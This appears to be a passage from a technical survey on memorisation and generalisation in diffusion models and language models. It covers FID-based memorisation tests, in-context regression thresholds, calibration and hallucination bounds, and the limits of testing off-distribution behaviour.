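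Larger training sets delayed memorisation and improved fidelity. Larger networks memorised sooner but reached better fidelity beforehand. The ratio of capacity to data therefore cannot alone explain the results, because if it did, larger networks would have reached worse fidelity. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved the best fidelity before memorisation. Theories of flat minima predict such benefits for the solution training ends at, but here they appeared during training.

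Marion and Wu measured fidelity with FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects image features onto many lines and measures how far the generated points would have to move along each line to match the real ones. They expected both distances to fall until memorisation began and then rise. In their main run, with 2,048 images, the distances fell, rose and fell again. In the middle of training, the network had a low training loss but generated images far from the target distribution.

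This *double descent* differs from the one in linear regression because it appeared in the distances to both the training and the test images. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned to remove strong and weak noise at different speeds, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no meaningful pattern, and the cause is still unknown. They did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet, though they point to signs of it in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for CelebA. The effect means that stopping training before the first copies appear does not guarantee good images.

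The distances to the training and test images stayed almost equal even after the network had begun to copy. The triangle inequality explains why. For generated images $G$ and any distance $D$ that satisfies it,

$$\big|D(G,\text{train})-D(G,\text{test})\big|\;\le\;D(\text{train},\text{test}).$$

The training and test images come from the same source, so the right-hand side is small. A model that copies the training set perfectly is at distance zero from the training images and $D(\text{train},\text{test})$ from the test images, so it scores extremely well on both. KL divergence would reveal the copying, because such a model gives new images zero probability, as in the example with ten draws. The denoising loss on held-out images also rises when memorisation begins, but Marion and Wu note that this loss is a poor guide to visual quality.

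Measuring FID against a much larger reference set can help reveal memorisation. Favero and colleagues trained a network on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured FID against all 60,000. FID rose after memorisation began because the output became less diverse. But FID can also rise because the images get worse, so a rise does not by itself identify copying.

### Memorisation without copies

Dodson and colleagues tested at which noise levels copying arises. They trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000, then generated images using one network for most noise levels and the other for the rest. The table shows the share of 256 generated images that were copies.

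| Noise levels handled by the other network | Mainly the 1,000-image network | Mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Large ($\sigma$ above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium (0.14 to 8.4) | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Small (below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Only the medium noise levels determined whether the model copied. Dodson and colleagues gave test images with very little noise to the network that had copied. It almost never returned something close to a training image, whereas the exact minimiser nearly always did. A network can therefore reproduce its training set without coming close to the minimum at every noise level.

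A network can also depend on its particular training images without copying any of them. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) compared how well strong models trained on CIFAR and ImageNet remove noise from training and held-out images. The models did better on training images, again mostly at medium noise levels, and the gap grew with training time and model size. As training continued, intermediate predictions during generation also became more similar to the training images relative to the held-out ones. Kaiser and Kollmann cite work by Jérôme Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which generated images moved closer to the training data while the test loss was still improving. Copying is therefore a late sign of dependence on the training set, and a model with no detectable copies can still be biased towards that set.

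Most of these experiments use models that generate images freely or from a class label. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) warns that such results may not hold for other models that generate images to match given information. One possible reason comes from Kaiser and Kollmann's toy model, where splitting the same data into more classes leaves fewer examples in each and should widen the gap.

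### A kernel model with three phases

In supervised learning, a kernel method can fit noisy labels with narrow spikes that barely affect its predictions elsewhere. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed such a method learning to remove noise from $d$-dimensional data when the number of training examples is proportional to $d$. They write the noisy input as $u=\rho x+\sigma z$, with $\rho^2+\sigma^2=1$, and train the model to predict the noise $z$. As in supervised learning, the solution combines a linear function with narrow spikes around the training examples. It passes through three phases.

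In the first phase, at training times of order $d$, the linear part learns the covariance of the data, and the error on new examples reaches its minimum. Further training makes the linear part worse. At times that grow like higher powers of $d$, the bumps fit the training examples so well that the training loss is almost zero. At a typical new input, however, the model predicts $u/\sigma$, which would be correct if the input were all noise, so its error is $\rho x/\sigma$. The model reaches the exact minimiser only at times longer than any power of $d$. The minimiser's prediction would be correct if the input came from some training example $x_k$, so its error is $\rho(x-x_k)/\sigma$. Since $x$ and $x_k$ are independent, the expected squared error is twice that of predicting $u/\sigma$.

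The table gives the expected squared error per dimension for Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction and $\rho^2=\sigma^2=1/2$. Always predicting zero noise would give an error of 1.

| Phase | Training loss | Error on new inputs | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of order $d$ | Falling | At least 0.5 | A Gaussian approximation to the data |
| Higher powers of $d$ | Almost zero | 1 | Neither the true distribution nor copies |
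| Longer than any power of $d$ | At its minimum | 2 | Copies |

In the second phase, the model overfits the loss and fails to match the true distribution, but it does not copy the training examples. Only one function minimises the denoising loss exactly, but a very different function can come close, so a training loss near zero does not imply copying. The bumps near the training examples do not affect generation because, in high dimensions, a path from random noise almost never passes near a training example. Overfitting is still harmful, since the model stops capturing the covariance of the data at about the same time as it overfits. The detailed proof for generated samples covers the first phase and only the beginning of the second.

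The theory also predicts that copying happens much later than experiments find. In the kernel model, the bumps only begin to form at a time of order $n$, and copying takes longer than any power of the dimension. The image networks produced copies after a number of steps proportional to $n$. The kernel model's late copying is consistent with the lower bound from Favero and colleagues, which sets only a minimum time, but the difference from experiments suggests that real networks come to copy through a faster process than this kernel allows.

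A more basic limitation is that, in the range the proof covers, the generated distribution is always approximately Gaussian and depends on the true distribution only through its mean and covariance. For example, if a feature of the data is close to −1 half the time and close to 1 the other half, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a value between −0.5 and 0.5 in 38% of draws. A model with this limitation could not generate realistic photographs or learn the rules of a grammar.

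Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compare this result to the limit on supervised kernel methods, which can learn only linear functions from this amount of data. They suggest that a model could exceed this limit if it learns features, if its architecture uses convolution or attention, or if the data have few underlying dimensions. Their model assumes none of these. It also uses a separate function for each noise level, whereas practical systems usually train a single network for all of them. The analysis therefore shows how a model can overfit without copying, but not how trained networks learn the structure that makes new images look real.

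## Sequence models tested against the distribution they were trained on

A language model gives an exact probability for any sequence of words, which makes it easier to test than an image generator. When the training data come from an artificial source with known probabilities, researchers can compare the model's probability for each sequence with the true one.

### Learned probabilities against true ones

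In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) built such a source by training GPT-2, an early transformer language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They generated a million new sentences from it, trained new networks on these, and calculated the probability of another 500,000 sentences under both the source and each network.

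The networks gave most of the test sentences too little probability. Some average shortfall is expected, because the mean shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Length may account for part of this trend, since rare sentences tend to be longer and small errors per word add up.

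LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences with up to 30 random edits each and found that the network gave too much probability to the heavily garbled versions. The missing probability did not go to common sentences. The network in this test had trained on 30 million freshly drawn sentences, and by then its error had largely stopped shrinking. It had the same architecture as the source, so the error more likely comes from training than from a lack of capacity.

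A model can also have a low KL divergence and be wrong about which sequences are the most probable. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, tested this with seven tokens and at most ten tokens per sequence, which gives about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to list. They measured the depth to which one must search the model's ranking to find all of the true top $k$ sequences. If the true top two are the model's first and ninth, the depth is nine. The depth was greatest for sources that combined regular patterns with random exceptions, and for those sources learning also added the most to the depth already needed in the sample's ranking.

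A single KL figure doesn't show where the errors are. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses text from a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states and emits a symbol at each move. The KL divergence is then a sum with one term per state, and each term is how often strings reach that state multiplied by the model's average error in predicting the next symbol there. As with rare prompts, a large error at a rarely reached state hardly changes the total.

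### Simple statistics first

Networks learn some parts of a distribution much earlier than others. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched only the simplest statistics of their training corpus. In unigram text, each token appears with its usual frequency but independently of the others. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts unigram text as well as possible, while a model that predicts grammatical sentences does worse.

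Between about 64 and 256 training steps, the loss on unigram text reached its first low point, followed by the loss on bigram text. Both losses then rose until around step 1,000 and fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the models had begun to use the earlier part of a text to infer what kind of text it was. The random seed made very little difference. Image classifiers went through a similar sequence. The researchers edited CIFAR-10 images to give them the average pixel values and correlations of another class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these images to that class, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

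*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extended the comparison to several architectures and training sets, using statistics of up to five consecutive tokens, and reported the same phases throughout. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a problem with measuring such statistics inside a network. The log probability of a token given the previous one is the sum of the token's overall log probability and a term for how much the previous token changes it. In two fully trained models, simple probes recovered the first term much better than the second, so a probe can appear to detect bigram knowledge when it mostly detects token frequencies.

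*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains why one such step takes so long. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain varies between sequences, so the network has to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself. Early in training, it predicts the next state from how often each state has appeared in the sequence. Much later, it switches abruptly to predicting from which states have followed the current one.

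The later method needs two attention layers working together. The first links each state to its predecessor, and the second finds earlier positions whose predecessor matches the current state. Each layer is nearly useless without the other, so at first the gradient for both is close to zero. Gibson and colleagues calculated that two weak correlations in the data still push both layers in the right direction. They also found that, with sequences of length $N$, the training time before the method appears grows like $N/\log N$ when the network predicts only the final state. Experiments with plain SGD matched these calculations, but the theory does not cover more sophisticated optimisers.

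### Regression problems in the prompt

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found transformers that matched a wider distribution than the one they trained on. The researchers drew $M$ weight vectors $w$, called tasks, from a Gaussian and kept them fixed throughout training. For each training sequence, they picked one task, drew 16 random eight-dimensional inputs $x$, and computed $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$ for each input. The network had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it, without being shown $w$. The inputs and noise were always new, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences.

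The true distribution of the training sequences contains only these $M$ tasks. The Gaussian behind them is wider and contains every possible task. Each distribution has its own best predictor, which averages over the tasks according to how well they fit the pairs seen so far. For the $M$ training tasks this is the *discrete minimum mean squared error* (dMMSE) estimator,

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

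where $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors that task $w_i$ makes on those pairs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, here 0.25. For the Gaussian it is ridge regression,

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Suppose the input has one dimension, the training tasks are lines of slope 1 and 3, and the prompt contains the single pair $x=1$, $y=2.2$. The dMMSE estimator gives slope 3 a weight of 83% and predicts a slope of 2.66, while ridge regression predicts 1.76. With many more pairs from a new line of slope 2.2, the ridge estimate approaches 2.2, but the dMMSE estimate approaches 3, the nearer of the only two slopes it allows.

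With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers performed like dMMSE, predicting well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As more tasks were added, they approached ridge regression much faster than dMMSE does. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this brought the networks closer to dMMSE, which has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

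The transformers predicted new tasks better than a version of dMMSE that replaces each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud of the best possible width, so simply blurring the stored tasks does not explain the result. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when training lasted four times as long. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

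### A trade of loss against complexity

The change can also happen within a single training run. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the same kind of problem. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 362 tasks or more, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

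Carroll and colleagues explain this by the tradeoff that singular learning theory derives for a Bayesian learner between loss and complexity, as measured by the local learning coefficient λ. Ridge regression needs no information about individual tasks, while dMMSE stores them all. With few tasks, dMMSE is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should lead straight to it. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so ridge regression should come first. With many tasks, dMMSE is much more complex for a tiny gain in accuracy, so the switch from ridge regression to dMMSE should come very late.

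Their estimates of λ partly support this account. Among networks that ended near dMMSE, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge stage appears. Above 32 tasks, however, it stopped rising, perhaps because the networks only approximated dMMSE. The account also does not explain why networks trained on many tasks never switch from ridge regression to dMMSE, since a Bayesian learner would always do so eventually. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning as possible reasons.

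Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numerical predictions. They reproduced the two regimes in regression, in classification and in a task where the network predicts draws from an urn. They write the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor after $N$ training steps as

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C,$$

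where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in loss and $\Delta C$ is its extra complexity. Instead of λ, they estimate complexity from the compressed size of the code and data that each predictor needs. With three constants fitted to part of the results, a mixture of the two predictors in these proportions explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch, which is proportional to $(\Delta C/\Delta L)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the ratio quadruples the time. Adding tasks raises $\Delta C$ and lowers $\Delta L$, so the switch may come later than the end of any practical training run. On this view, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may partly reflect how long they trained their models. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many urns still moved slowly towards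 the memorising predictor. They also dispute the label "non-Bayesian", because a Bayesian who prefers simple predictors can rationally choose ridge regression.

Every training step in these experiments uses new sequences, so more steps also mean more data. This removes one objection to applying Bayesian theory to training, but the objection that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior remains. The fit is impressive given that it uses only three constants, but it depends on the assumptions that only two predictors compete and that compressed file size reflects what is complex for a transformer.

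### Speed and capacity

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in their Markov-chain networks and traced them to different causes. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised the chains without learning the general method. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, they learned the general method first and memorised later. The upper figure was extrapolated from the delay before memorisation, which grew in proportion to $(7000-K)^{-2}$ for $K$ chains. By that formula, the delay is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

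The lower threshold depends on which method develops first. Whichever part of the network predicts better early on receives more of the gradient, which slows learning in the other part even if that part would eventually predict better. To test this, the researchers slowed the learning of the general method without changing what any setting of the weights computes, and the lower threshold roughly doubled. This change does not affect a Bayesian learner's preferences, so loss and complexity alone cannot determine whether the general method appears. The researchers attribute the upper threshold to the network's limited capacity to store chains.

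| Networks | Number of tasks or chains | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | 16,384 to 32,768 | More training leads towards ridge regression instead of away from it |
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | 2,048 to 4,096 | The same |
| Carroll and colleagues, two layers | 128 to 362 | Fully trained networks resemble ridge regression instead of dMMSE |
| Gibson and colleagues, two layers | About 94 | The general method appears during training |
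| Gibson and colleagues, two layers | About 7,000 | The general method should last indefinitely |

### Calibration on natural text

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so researchers test for properties that a matching model would have. One is *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 70% of the statements to which a model gives a 70% probability are true. A model that matches the true distribution is calibrated when it predicts text from that distribution, but a calibrated model may match it poorly. Suppose "yes" follows one kind of question 90% of the time and another, equally common kind 10% of the time. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet its KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.37 nats per answer.

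Calibration to text also differs from calibration to facts. If half of the training text on a subject is wrong, a model that matches it perfectly reproduces the errors half the time. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, which is misleading when errors take many forms. If the correct answer appears half the time and ten different errors split the other half equally, a model that only copies frequencies assigns the correct answer ten times the probability of any one error.

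Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together, so that a network that simply copied frequencies would give the correct answer exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct answer 59.0%, and smaller networks showed no preference on the main data set. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer got 43.5% to 48.8%, which Krestnikov attributes to differences in length. The networks came fairly close to the frequencies in their data, and the small departure favoured answers with a regular pattern, whether or not they were true.

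Facts that the training text rarely mentions create a conflict between matching the distribution and being right. If the text contains $n$ independent mentions of facts, the expected share of mentions whose fact appears only once is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, where the sum runs over the probability $p$ of each fact. The chance that the next mention concerns a fact absent from the text is $\sum p(1-p)^{n}$, which is almost the same. If a fifth of the mentions are of facts that appear once, about a fifth of new mentions will concern facts absent from the text. To match this, the model must give a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. The training text does not determine which of these are true, and for an unknown birthday about 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

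*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) proves a lower bound on a model's rate of false statements. The bound approaches the share of facts seen once as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in a large training set. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues apply a similar argument to pre-trained language models. They add that most benchmarks reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, which encourages the errors to persist through later training. The bound does not apply to a model that declines to answer, but such a model no longer matches the text it first learned from.

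### How later training changes the target

Developers usually train a language model further before they release it. Fine-tuning on selected examples still uses log loss, so it moves the model towards the distribution of those examples. This need not make the output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses artificial languages with known probabilities. In one of these languages, the next token is typically about as uncertain as a choice among 177 equally likely tokens. In one experiment, the models initially produce only the 32 most common tokens, whatever the context. The paper concludes that fine-tuning corrects both too little and too much variety.

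Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers, so there is no longer a distribution of examples to match. A common method maximises the expected reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the new model $\pi$ to the original model $p$. The best solution is

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, cannot tell which questions have which answer, and receives a reward of 1 for being right. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimal model gives the first answer 98.8% of the time, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Its probabilities no longer measure how likely each answer is to be correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows a similar loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but the model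 was much less so after further training. Poor calibration in a released model is therefore weak evidence about how closely the pre-trained model matched its training data.

### Equal training loss and different behaviour

None of these measurements covers inputs outside the training distribution. Networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on such inputs, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed systems. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, in which networks could learn either of two rules from the same data, is a clean example. Gibson and colleagues trained networks from 64 random seeds on identical data with 94 chains. Some seeds produced networks that could handle new chains, while others did not within 50,000 steps. This is a weaker example because the two groups did not necessarily have equal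 loss.

In the regression experiments, dMMSE is the single best predictor under the training loss, yet above the threshold the networks learn a simpler solution instead. Raventós and colleagues welcome this solution because it works on new tasks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the data specify the wanted behaviour exactly but training produces a simpler rule that only approximates it. The same bias towards simplicity could produce either result, depending on whether the details left out of the simpler solution matter.

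Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also present the view that trial and error may be enough to make later systems behave as intended, since machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how internal structure affects generalisation. The small experiments lend this some support, because a test on the right inputs exposed the difference every time. In reply, they point to steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safe design required thermodynamics. They consider another objection plausible, that the necessary understanding may be out of reach and effort would then be better spent on safeguards around deployed systems.

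The disagreement depends largely on whether testers can identify the important inputs in advance. Wang and Murfet could, because they knew both candidate rules and had removed the strings on which the two rules differ. For a model trained on natural text, nobody has a list of the rules that fit the training data.
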